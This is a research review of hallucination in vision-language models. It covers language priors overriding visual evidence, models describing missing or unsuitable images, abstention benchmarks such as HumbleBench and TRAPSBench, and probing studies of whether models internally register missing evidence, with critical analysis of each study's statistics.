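*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) measured such an expectation using images of construction sites. Zhou made 355 pairs of images, with the same worker close to an excavator in one and well clear of it in the other. A third version of each scene had no worker. The models had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE", depending on whether the worker was close enough for the machine to strike. The margins in the table are the logit for "HAZARD" minus the logit for "SAFE".

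| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, margin | Answers "HAZARD" | InternVL3.5-8B, margin | Answers "HAZARD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 76% | 8.03 | 100% |
| Worker close | 1.31 | 85% | 9.06 | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's margin by 1.48, and moving that worker into danger raised it by another 0.62. The question was about the worker's position, but the worker's presence had 2.4 times as much effect. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2.

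Qwen and InternVL had both encoded whether workers were near or far. Linear probes distinguished the two cases with AUROCs of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own scores. The information about position reached the language model, but the association between workers, excavators and danger outweighed it.

The experiment does not show that this association came from text, since the models also trained on images. A prior is also hard to distinguish from a threshold, because each adds a constant to the log-odds. A model that treated missed hazards as very serious would also raise many false alarms. Zhou therefore compared the best possible threshold with a correction that steered Qwen's activations only when the probe indicated a distant worker. When both methods caught 78% of the real hazards, the threshold cleared 36% of the safe scenes and steering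 cleared 58%, so a better threshold alone would have left useful evidence unused.

The problem also appeared in unedited photographs. Qwen flagged 65 of 70 real violations but cleared only 8 of 70 safe scenes that contained both a worker and an excavator. The remedy did not transfer to these photographs, where the probe for position did no better than chance.

Similar associations can also lead models to report objects that aren't in the image. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, selected photographs that contained a dining table but lacked its usual companions, such as people, cups or bottles. Models often reported the missing items. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a type of object hallucination that persists after researchers mask the region the model attends to most, and attributes it to expectations from context.

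Saini's team trace the problem to what they call over-alignment. Training pulls visual vectors towards text vectors so that the language model can process them, and in their view this carries statistical patterns of language into the visual tokens. They found the few directions along which the vectors for caption text vary most, then subtracted each visual token's component along those directions. The rate of invented objects that usually accompany those in the image fell by more than half on average. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, though the share of objects in the image that it mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%.

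Probes for 80 object types also became more accurate after the subtraction. Removing directions can't add information, so the visual tokens must already have contained the information about these objects in a less accessible form. The removed directions seem to represent generic filler more than a language prior about particular objects, such as an expectation that bedrooms have lamps. Before the subtraction, the logit lens decoded many patches as "a", "in" or a punctuation mark, and afterwards as words like "bench" and "refrigerator".

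### Which layers push towards the wrong answer

Other researchers have looked for the prior inside the language model. Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens before and after both steps in each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 50 questions from POPE's adversarial version, to measure how far the model favoured the right answer over the wrong one.

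| LLaVA's answer | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (40 questions) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Wrong (10 questions) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence and that feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 introduce language priors that can override that evidence. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) similarly argues that visual evidence weakens through successive layers while language priors accumulate.

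This conclusion rests on only ten wrong answers, and part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The contributions of attention and the feed-forward blocks add up to the model's final preference, apart from any preference present before the first layer, so at least one of them will usually have a negative total when the final answer is wrong. The data do point to the feed-forward blocks, but they don't show that the blocks' contribution is a language prior. The same blocks pushed strongly towards the right answer in the other 40 questions, and they also process the visual information that attention delivers. Repeating the measurement with a blank image would show how much of the push comes from text alone.

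The remedy, FADE, had modest effects. It reduces the output of selected feed-forward blocks, by 60% at layer 18 in LLaVA. Accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 85.1% to 85.2% for one set of photographs, but fell from 80.4% to 79.5% and from 81.5% to 81.1% for two others. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

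Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervene more selectively in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*. They split each attention head's output into the part that comes from visual tokens and the part that comes from text tokens, then estimate how the yes-no margin would change without each part. If removing a head's text part would lower the margin by 0.3 and removing its visual part would raise it by 0.2, the text is pushing towards "Yes" and the image towards "No". When a head's two parts conflict like this and the head is among those that rely least on the image, the method weakens the text part and leaves the visual part unchanged. They report fewer hallucinations across five benchmarks.

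But text tokens carry visual information too, because the question's tokens have already attended to the image. In *Believing Is Seeing*, the share of the image's effect that passed through the question ranged from almost none in Fuyu to more than half in Gemma-3. Reducing the influence of text tokens in a model like Gemma-3 could therefore remove visual evidence along with the expectations learned from text.

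*Believing Is Seeing* also found that visual evidence follows much the same path through the model whether or not it conflicts with the prior, so there may be no separate mechanism for overriding the image that could be switched off. Tripling the output of the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the answer supported by the image produced that answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed the prior.

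### Misleading questions

The wording of a question can also mislead a model. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from that of learned expectations by making the image, the question and common knowledge point to three different answers. For example, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers while the question mentions six and most drones have four. The model's answer then indicates which source it followed. The benchmark has 300 samples, each used for two such tests, and Lu's team ran it on eleven open models.

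| Model | Followed the image | Followed the question's text | Followed the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

All eleven models followed the prior more often than the misleading text. Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models resisted misleading text much better, but the 32-billion-parameter model still followed the prior in nearly 30% of tests.

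These figures probably overstate how often priors override something the model has perceived. Lu's team screened the samples by requiring each model to answer correctly about an ordinary image and to give the usual answer without an image. A model that can't count propellers would pass this screening for an ordinary drone, because the picture, the text and the prior all point to four. If it then saw a drone with eight propellers, it might choose four because it has no better evidence. The usual answer was also always option A, in both the screening and the main tests, so any preference for the first option would count as reliance on the prior.

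### The case against the prior account

Zhang and colleagues argue that language priors do not drive hallucinations about attributes. They asked three models whether objects had a particular colour, material or state (for example, whether a jacket was leather), and analysed 3,597 questions per model whose right answer was "No". Their "visual signal" is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit with the real image, and their "prior signal" is the same difference when a plain grey image replaces it. They correlated each signal with the model's false "Yes" answers.

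The visual signal correlated strongly with these errors, but it is the model's full answer, and by the formula above it already includes the prior. Its sign *is* the answer. When the right answer is "No", a positive visual signal is an error by definition. If a model gets a share $p$ of such questions wrong, this forces Spearman's rank correlation between the signal and the errors to be

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

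The second and third columns below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | False "Yes" answers | Correlation forced by the definition | Reported, visual signal | Reported, prior signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5% | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.0% | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.7% | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.066 |

The reported correlations match the forced values to three decimal places, so they say nothing about the cause of the errors.

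The prior signal's correlations are not forced, and they are low, corresponding to AUROCs of about 0.62, 0.54 and 0.54. But a prior can cause many errors without predicting which questions a model will get wrong. Suppose the prior is +2 on four questions, and the visual evidence is −3, −2.5, −1.5 and −1. The totals for the last two are positive, so the model wrongly answers "Yes" to them. Without the prior it would get all four right, yet the prior can't correlate with the errors because it is the same for every question.

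Zhang's team also examined 278 colour questions in which the grey image favoured "Yes" and the real image favoured "No", and found no hallucinations. This result was guaranteed, because the team had selected only cases in which the model correctly answered "No". These cases show that an image can overturn a prior. Measuring how often it fails to would also require the cases in which the prior favoured "Yes" and the model still answered "Yes" to the real image.

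Their other evidence is that two correction methods, visual contrastive decoding and a variant that uses a misleading instruction instead of noise, did not reduce false "Yes" answers about colour. The rates are unchanged in one of the paper's tables and rise by about three to four points in another. Given what Bendre and colleagues found, this result provides little evidence about priors.

The team's own correction, which also suppresses the prior, did reduce these errors. It subtracts a scaled version of the grey-image prior from the answer. The false "Yes" rate for colour fell from 33.8% to 22.2% for Qwen, from 31.6% to 15.4% for InternVL and from 47.2% to 29.8% for LLaVA. For Qwen, this was about 196 fewer errors. If the scaling factor is positive, subtracting the prior can turn "Yes" into "No" only where the prior favoured "Yes". On that assumption, Qwen gave a false "Yes" in line with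 its prior at least 196 times, compared with 147 times when the image overturned the prior.

After the correction, the models also confirmed fewer correct colours. The published figures imply that the share Qwen confirmed fell from 84% to 72%, and that the shares for the other two models fell by about 16 points each. Sensitivity ($d'$) was about 1.4, 1.5 and 1.0 for the three models before the correction and 1.3, 1.5 and 1.0 after it. The models became less willing to say "Yes", but no better at telling one colour from another. Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as a misplaced threshold.

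Their strongest evidence concerns materials. For words such as "rubber", "paper" and "leather", Qwen did not favour "Yes" when shown a grey image, but with real images it still gave false "Yes" answers to 44%, 42% and 26% of the questions. Subtracting a neutral or negative prior can't correct these errors, so the real image must have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. But a grey image contains no scene, so testing with one can't measure the expectations that a scene triggers. An office desk, for example, may lead the model to expect paper before it has identified the material of the object on the desk.

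For materials, the team also had Qwen decline questions about words whose average visual signal was low relative to its spread. The false "Yes" rate fell from 15.7% to 10.2%, while the model declined 14.2% of questions. Declining the same number at random would have lowered the rate only to about 13.5%. Knowing which words a model handles badly is therefore useful, but the rule ignores the particular photograph, so it would treat a question about a rubber boot the same way whether the boot was in bright light or in shadow.

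## What models say when the image is missing, hidden or unclear

If models hallucinate because they do not recognise their perceptual limits, it makes sense to check first whether they recognise the most obvious one, a missing image. When a user asks about a photograph but forgets to attach it, the model receives no visual tokens, so it could detect the problem without perceiving anything. It is harder to detect that an image is the wrong one, and harder still to detect that a relevant detail is too small or faint to make out.

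### No image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. To measure how often models produce mirages, they built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as plain text, with no image or system prompt. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image.

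GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

This method could count some harmless replies, such as general advice on reading X-rays, because they don't mention the missing image or express doubt. In the published examples, though, the models described details of images they had not been given. GPT-5 wrote a report on a chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

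Common test instructions made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than their models did through the programming interface, but adding the attachment line raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. The team suspects that the line disables a guardrail. The line also falsely indicates that an image exists, so a model that relies on what its user says might reasonably respond as if there were one.

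### Telling the model that the image is missing

The same team ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. That figure overstates how much they can infer from text, because some guesses are correct. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on three of the benchmarks, with the third column calculated from the published counts.

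| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's accuracy without images was 63% of its accuracy with them. Random guessing would reach 33% of its accuracy with images, so GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its advantage over guessing without images.

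Asadi and colleagues then repeated the three tests, but told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to give its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23, rose in five and stayed the same in two. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each subject, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times.

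The team concludes that the model has two modes, one in which it behaves as though an image exists and picks up hidden patterns in the questions, and another in which it reasons more conservatively from the text. The result does show that GPT-5.1 behaves differently when told the image is missing than when the image is missing without notice.

It doesn't show that GPT-5.1 had failed to detect that the image was missing. The new instruction announced the missing image but also asked for a guess, which might make a model reason less carefully whether or not it has detected the absence. Testing two more prompts would help separate these effects, one that announces the missing image without asking for a guess and one that asks for a guess with the image still attached. The original prompts also required the model to choose exactly one option, so a model that had detected the absence could not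 report it without breaking the instructions.

### Developers' own tests

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), earlier models would invent answers when a user asked about an unavailable image. OpenAI therefore removed important content from some training requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. It then tested GPT-5 on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed.

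| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images, deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, share of warranted abstentions made | 44% | 53% |

The first row shows that a developer can remove most of this behaviour, although GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The second row suggests that the improvement was narrow. GPT-5 still failed to abstain in nearly half of the cases where it should have on AbstentionBench, which consists of questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer.

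GPT-5 also produced mirages on Phantom-0. The two tests are not directly comparable, because they use different questions and judging rules, and some of the Phantom-0 runs had reasoning turned off or set low. But a model trained to detect a missing input in one format may still fail to detect one in another.

Later models seem to handle missing inputs better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports a score of 93.8% on missing context for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a previous best of 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores cover missing context as a whole, so they don't measure how often either model describes an absent image. The Phantom-0 rates come from models released in 2025 and may not apply to the flagship models of late 2026.

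### A wrong or blank image

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by pairing each question in turn with its proper image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field and a plain black rectangle. The 19,004 pairs covered ten fields, from chest X-rays to scanned documents.

They report that the models produced mirages on 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs. Only three-quarters of the inputs were unsuitable, so 75% was the highest possible rate. Multiplying by 4/3 shows that the models answered without expressing uncertainty for 76% to 100% of the unsuitable images.

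These rates may be somewhat too high, because a different image from the same field can sometimes support an answer. For example, a model can answer whether an X-ray shows a fracture from another patient's X-ray. But even if the models answered every question paired with a same-field image, and all those answers were legitimate, Claude Opus 4.8 would still have answered at least 65% of the questions paired with black or out-of-field images, and GPT-5.4 at least 95%.

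The team also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank while answering. The table gives the results, converted into rates for each kind of input. The last column is an upper limit because the published accuracy also counts confusing unrelated and blank images as an error.

| Model | Unsuitable images answered, ordinary prompt | Unsuitable images accepted, asked to classify | Suitable images rejected, asked to classify |
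|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | at most 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | at most 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | at most 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 10% | at most 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% | at most 18% |

The first three models could tell most unsuitable images from suitable ones when asked to, but otherwise seldom mentioned that an image was unsuitable. They rejected very few suitable images when asked, so increased caution alone doesn't explain the difference. He and Chen found a similar gap between answering questions and judging whether those questions were answerable. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, accepted most unsuitable images even when asked to classify them, so failing to mention what it can detect is not its only problem.

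Inconsistent answers were a weak sign that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lacked the visual evidence it needed. The team sampled 11 answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied, since a model that invents an image could invent a different one each time. This measure separated suitable from unsuitable images with an AUROC of 0.606. Invented answers can be consistent if they come from the same expectation every time. The model's own classification reached 0.824 and a probe on its hidden state reached 0.903, although the three scores come from different subsets of the data.

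Miah and colleagues propose a separate detector that checks the image before the model's answer reaches the user. It compares the question's CLIP vector with the vectors of image patches at each layer of a CLIP encoder and averages the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, the matches should strengthen in later layers. The final score combines CLIP's overall similarity between image and question (50%), the strength of late matches (25%), the gain from early to late layers (15%) and the steepness of the rise (10%).

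With this score and a check for blank images, the detector accepted 10% of unsuitable images but may have rejected up to 36% of suitable ones. Asking a strong model to classify the image may therefore be the better safeguard. The detector measures only whether an image is relevant, and a relevant photograph can still be too dark for a model to answer the question.

### Whether a model may assume that an image exists

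A possible defence of mirages is that answering is reasonable. People who ask about a photograph usually mean to share it, and test questions nearly always have an answer. A model trained mostly on such questions would have learned to answer them.

This defence works well for benchmarks. When a prompt requires an answer and a wrong one isn't penalised, a model should always choose the most likely option. Asadi and colleagues showed how well this can work by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score without images is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about whether the model recognises its limits.

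The defence is much weaker for Phantom-0. A model may assume that the user meant to attach a photograph of a car, but this gives it no reason to think the licence plate is BYR 3342. The chance of guessing a plate correctly is close to zero, so answering is a mistake whenever a wrong answer is appreciably worse than no answer. It would be more sensible to ask for the photograph again. The defence also fails for a black rectangle, because the user did attach an image and it contains nothing to answer from.

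If models describe missing images because training taught them to answer everything, they may be able to detect that an image is missing but fail to act on it. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 and the success of the classification prompt both fit this explanation. They do not show that it holds for ordinary hallucinations, where the model has a real photograph and must judge whether one particular detail is clear enough to describe.

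### A part removed from a photograph

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious kind of absence in *MissingBench-Verified*. They edited photographs of everyday objects to remove one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. For each of the 452 edited images and its original, they asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

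The team tested nine models in October 2026. The table shows four of them, with sensitivity ($d'$) calculated from the published rates.

| Answered "not visible" | Part removed | Part present | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 2.9% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 0.2% | 2.8 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 3.8% | 1.5 |
| Human annotators | 97.6% | 0.0% | above 5 |

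Gemini 3.8 Flash detected far more removed parts than GPT-6.1 Sol, but it was not clearly better at distinguishing edited photographs from originals. GPT-6.1 Sol was much more reluctant to answer "not visible", and gave that answer wrongly for only one original photograph. Its $d'$ is therefore imprecise, and two more such mistakes would lower it to 2.4. Making the models more or less willing to answer "not visible" would not bring any of them close to the annotators. The annotators' score is slightly inflated, however, because their answers also decided which images the team re-edited.

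All nine models missed the same 73 parts. Every model's wrong answers were more often "clearly visible" than "hard to see". "Hard to see" made up about 49% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's wrong answers, compared with 5% of MiMo's. When the test was repeated, between 6% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, switched between "not visible" and one of the other two options.

When the team asked five models to list the parts they could see, without naming any, the ranking was the same as before. The models listed 86% to 90% of the parts that were present, but also 20% to 49% of those that had been removed, so naming the part in the question was not the main cause of the errors.

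The team then gave each model a simulated report from an object detector, which correctly stated that the part was not detected. When the report came after the model's first answer, with a request to reconsider, the average rate of "not visible" answers rose from 50.6% to 66.1%. Between 44% and 85% of the initial errors remained. Keeping the original answer could be reasonable, because real detectors did poorly on these photographs, with the best of the three tested reaching an AUROC of 0.64.

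Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden state just before its reply. From the second layer onwards, the probe separated edited from original photographs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. The model's immediate answer reached an AUROC of 0.82. After reasoning, the model answered "not visible" for only 29% of the edited images.

The probe may have detected the editing rather than the missing part, so this result may not show that the model had registered the missing part without reporting it. A generative image editor produced 64% of the edited photographs, and redrawing an image can leave traces throughout it. The probe already reached 0.87 after one layer. In a separate test on the visual tokens, a probe worked as well on an area far from the removed part (0.734) as on the area where the part had been (0.727). A better test would compare these photographs with ones from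 which the same editor had removed something irrelevant.

Activation steering and a more careful prompt both lowered the model's threshold for reporting missing parts, but neither made it better at telling edited images from originals. Adding the average difference in activations between edited and original images raised correct reports of missing parts from 27.9% to 65.2%. But false reports on the originals also rose, from 2.8% to 21.8%, so $d'$ went from about 1.3 to 1.2. Telling the model to be a careful inspector and work step by step also increased both correct and false reports, and left $d'$ almost unchanged.

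A clear photograph of a bicycle without a handlebar contains all the evidence needed to answer "not visible", so the test also does not quite measure whether a model recognises the limits of what it can see. If the model reports a handlebar, that is an ordinary object hallucination, and a learned association between bicycles and handlebars may be enough to explain it.

### No offered answer is correct

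*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, attributes and relations in photographs. The last of the five options is always "None of the above", which lets models explicitly reject a false premise and is correct for 14.6% of the questions. It means that the image contradicts or fails to support the other four options, whereas the refusal option in MM-SAP means that the model can't tell.

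Of the 27 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 77.3%. It chose "None of the above" for only 51.8% of the questions where that was correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large proprietary models, did so for 52.4%. Models that were better at picking the correct option were not always better at rejecting all the options when none was correct. Qwen3-VL-235B was right on 83.0% of the questions that had a correct ordinary option, more than any other model, but it rejected all the options in only 34.6% of the cases where it should have.

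Five people also answered samples of the questions. When "None of the above" was the right answer, they chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best model on the same questions. Several models were more accurate than the people on the other questions. This comparison included only eight "None of the above" questions per person, so the 15-point difference comes from about six answers out of 40. In a larger comparison, the researchers replaced the correct option for the people and removed it for the models. People rejected all the options in 62.0% of these cases and the open models in 24.3% on average, though one of those models, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, reached 60.8%.

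Telling 20 open models to choose "None of the above" when the evidence was insufficient raised their correct rejections from 25.7% to 37.4%, but also raised their wrong rejections from 5.2% to 11.2%. The models became more cautious but no better at distinguishing insufficient evidence from sufficient evidence. Their average $d'$, which measures that ability, fell from 1.15 to 1.02.

Tong and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise, which supports none of the ordinary options. The open models chose "None of the above" 54.1% of the time on average, but VILA1.5 did so for 12.7% of the questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 90.5%. An instruction to rely strictly on visual evidence raised the average to 66.5%, although it lowered DeepSeek-VL2's rate from 71.0% to 5.7%.

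Miah and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It answered for 98% of their unsuitable images under the ordinary prompt, yet it rejected most noise images when the question offered a way to do so. The images differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. But when real photographs did not support any of the ordinary options, the model chose "None of the above" only 32.3% of the time. Having a way to reject the options was not enough, because the model also had to perceive that none of them fit the image. In one published error, it treated a loaf on the table as one of the sandwiches the question asked about.

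### Detail that is present but hard to see

The most direct test of the claim about ordinary hallucination would be to make a visible detail gradually harder to see until the model starts getting it wrong, and check whether its confidence also falls. The question would stay the same throughout, so the model could not tell from the wording whether it was answerable.

Suppose a tester photographs a lamp from different distances and asks a model whether its shade is green or white. The two colours are equally common, so a model that can't make out the colour should be right half the time. The figures below are invented to show two possible outcomes.

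| Height of lamp in image | Right answers, both models | Average confidence, model A | Average confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 20 pixels | 80% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 pixels | 52% | 55% | 95% |

Model A's confidence falls as its accuracy falls. If it still answered every question, its threshold for answering would be too low, and a rule to abstain when confidence is low could help. Model B remains confident even when its accuracy is almost at chance, so the same rule would do little. If both models named a colour every time, users would see no difference between them.

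The choice of detail matters because a model without visual evidence should fall back on its prior. If 90% of bedrooms have a lamp, a model can be 90% confident that a hidden lamp is there and still be well calibrated. Using the colour of the lampshade as the detail avoids this problem, provided the rest of the room doesn't hint at it.

Average confidence would not be enough either, because a model could learn to lower its confidence equally for all small objects. At 20 pixels, where one answer in five is wrong, the tester should therefore also calculate the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Heavy blur would introduce another shortcut, since a model could abstain whenever a picture looked blurred. Moving the lamp farther away in a sharp photograph is a stricter test because the overall image quality does not indicate that the lamp is hard to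 see.

Some experiments cover parts of this design. The blur experiment in *Believing Is Seeing* shows how models' answers changed but not whether the models became less sure. Zhu and colleagues added noise to images, but their questions were unanswerable from the start, so there was no fall in accuracy to compare with confidence. The noise images in HumbleBench are at the far end of the scale, where nothing is left to see. A model could pass that test by recognising noise and still be as overconfident as model B about a lamp 5 pixels tall.

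## Whether models register missing evidence internally

When a model describes something it cannot see, its answer does not show whether its activations reflect the missing evidence. Pramono and colleagues at Meta used their benchmark TRAPSBench to look for such a signal, and concluded that models do register missing evidence but fail to express it.

### Matched pairs of videos

TRAPSBench has 1,404 pairs of items, each a video with a question. One item in each pair is answerable, and the other differs from it in a single respect that makes it unanswerable. The videos come from a physics simulator, which also supplies the right answers.

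| Set | Pairs | What makes the second item unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | 202 | A wall blocks the view of what happens |
| Early ending | 500 | The video stops before dice settle, a ball lands or a seesaw tips |
| Unobservable detail | 202 | The video is intact, but the question asks for something it can't show |
| False premise | 500 | The video is intact, but the question assumes something untrue, such as a ball of a colour that isn't there |

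The scenes that end early are chaotic. Tiny differences in how the objects start out change the result, so a viewer can't work out the ending from the part shown.

The team tested 16 models. Three models, including one of the 16, read each reply without seeing the video and decided by majority vote whether it was an answer or an abstention.

### The PECS score

The benchmark's main measure is PECS, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

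$$\text{PECS} = A \times \max(0,\ H - F)$$

Here $A$ is the share of answerable items that the model gets right, $H$ is the share of unanswerable items that it declines, and $F$ is the share of answerable items that it declines. A model that never abstains scores zero because $H$ and $F$ are both zero, and so does a model that always abstains.

The best score under the benchmark's standard prompt, which does not mention abstaining, was 0.292, by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

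| Set | $A$ | $H$ | $F$ | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | 73.9% | 44.1% | 2.6% | 0.306 |
| Early ending | 53.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 0.222 |
| Unobservable detail | 76.6% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 0.293 |
| False premise | 49.7% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.347 |

For the early endings, the calculation is 0.533 × (0.427 − 0.010), or 0.222. The overall score is the average of the four results in the last column. Averaging $A$, $H$ and $F$ first and then applying the formula would give 0.303 instead.

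Half of the overall score comes from sets in which the video is intact but the question is flawed. A model can detect some of these flaws from the wording alone, such as when a question asks for the weight of a colour. On the two sets where the video lacks the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 0.264.

### What a permissive prompt changes

The standard prompt tells the model that it is part of a robot, that its output guides real-time decisions and that it should provide a final answer. The permissive prompt adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence is insufficient. With that addition, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83% of the unanswerable items, up from 30%, but on only 4.2% of the answerable ones, up from 1.5%.

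A lower threshold for abstaining would raise both rates, so the table also gives sensitivity ($d'$) for five models on the hidden-outcome videos.

| Model | Declined under standard prompt: unanswerable / answerable | $d'$ | Declined under permissive prompt: unanswerable / answerable | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.3% / 0.7% | 0.2 | 74.4% / 2.0% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8% / 3.0% | 1.0 | 84.3% / 6.6% | 2.5 |
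| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.9% / 2.0% | 0.8 | 10.9% / 3.0% | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7% / 4.3% | 0.5 | 58.4% / 35.8% | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 21.8% / 15.9% | 0.2 | 33.7% / 20.0% | 0.4 |

The two closed models became much better at detecting when the outcome was hidden, which a lower threshold for abstaining can't explain by itself. GPT-5's first $d'$ is imprecise because it rests on a handful of abstentions, but the improvement is too large for this imprecision to explain. The improvement doesn't require extended reasoning either. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 went from declining 3.8% of the unanswerable videos to 69.5%, while its unwarranted abstentions rose only from 0.3% to 2.5%.

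The three open models hardly improved. Gemma abstained far more often, but almost as indiscriminately as before. The team examined the activations of these same three models, so the internal evidence comes from models that permission to abstain hardly helped on these videos, while the clearest behavioural evidence of a blocked signal comes from models that outside researchers can't probe.

### Probes that transfer between kinds of scene

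Pramono's team trained linear probes to tell unanswerable items from answerable ones. Unlike VELens, which tests for evidence of a particular attribute, these probes test for a sign that evidence is missing.

Probes trained and tested on the same set reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer onwards in all three models. The team does not count this as evidence, because a video with a wall looks different from one without. They rely instead on probes trained on one set and tested on another. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

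| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC, wrongly answered cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | Early ending | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| Early ending | Hidden outcome | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| Hidden outcome | False premise | 0.913 | 0.866 |
| False premise | Hidden outcome | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| Unobservable detail | Early ending | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| False premise | Unobservable detail | 0.573 | 0.507 |

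For the last column, the team trained and tested probes only on the unanswerable items that the model had answered anyway, along with their answerable partners. The model abstained on none of these items, so a probe that only detected an upcoming abstention would fail. The scores barely fell, but the restriction removed few of the hidden-outcome and early-ending videos because Qwen3-VL-8B seldom abstained on them.

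The third row is good evidence that the probe is not a wall detector. Both items in a false-premise pair use the same video, so detecting walls would not help to separate them. The first two rows are more open to doubt. A wall and an early ending both remove an event from view, so a probe could transfer between them by detecting that less happens on screen.

Detection also seems to depend on how conspicuous the gap is. A simpler classifier, which assigned each item to the group with the closer average activation, flagged 89% of the unanswerable scenes with something behind a wall but only 34% of those at a tunnel exit. For three kinds of early ending, it flagged between 7% and 18%.

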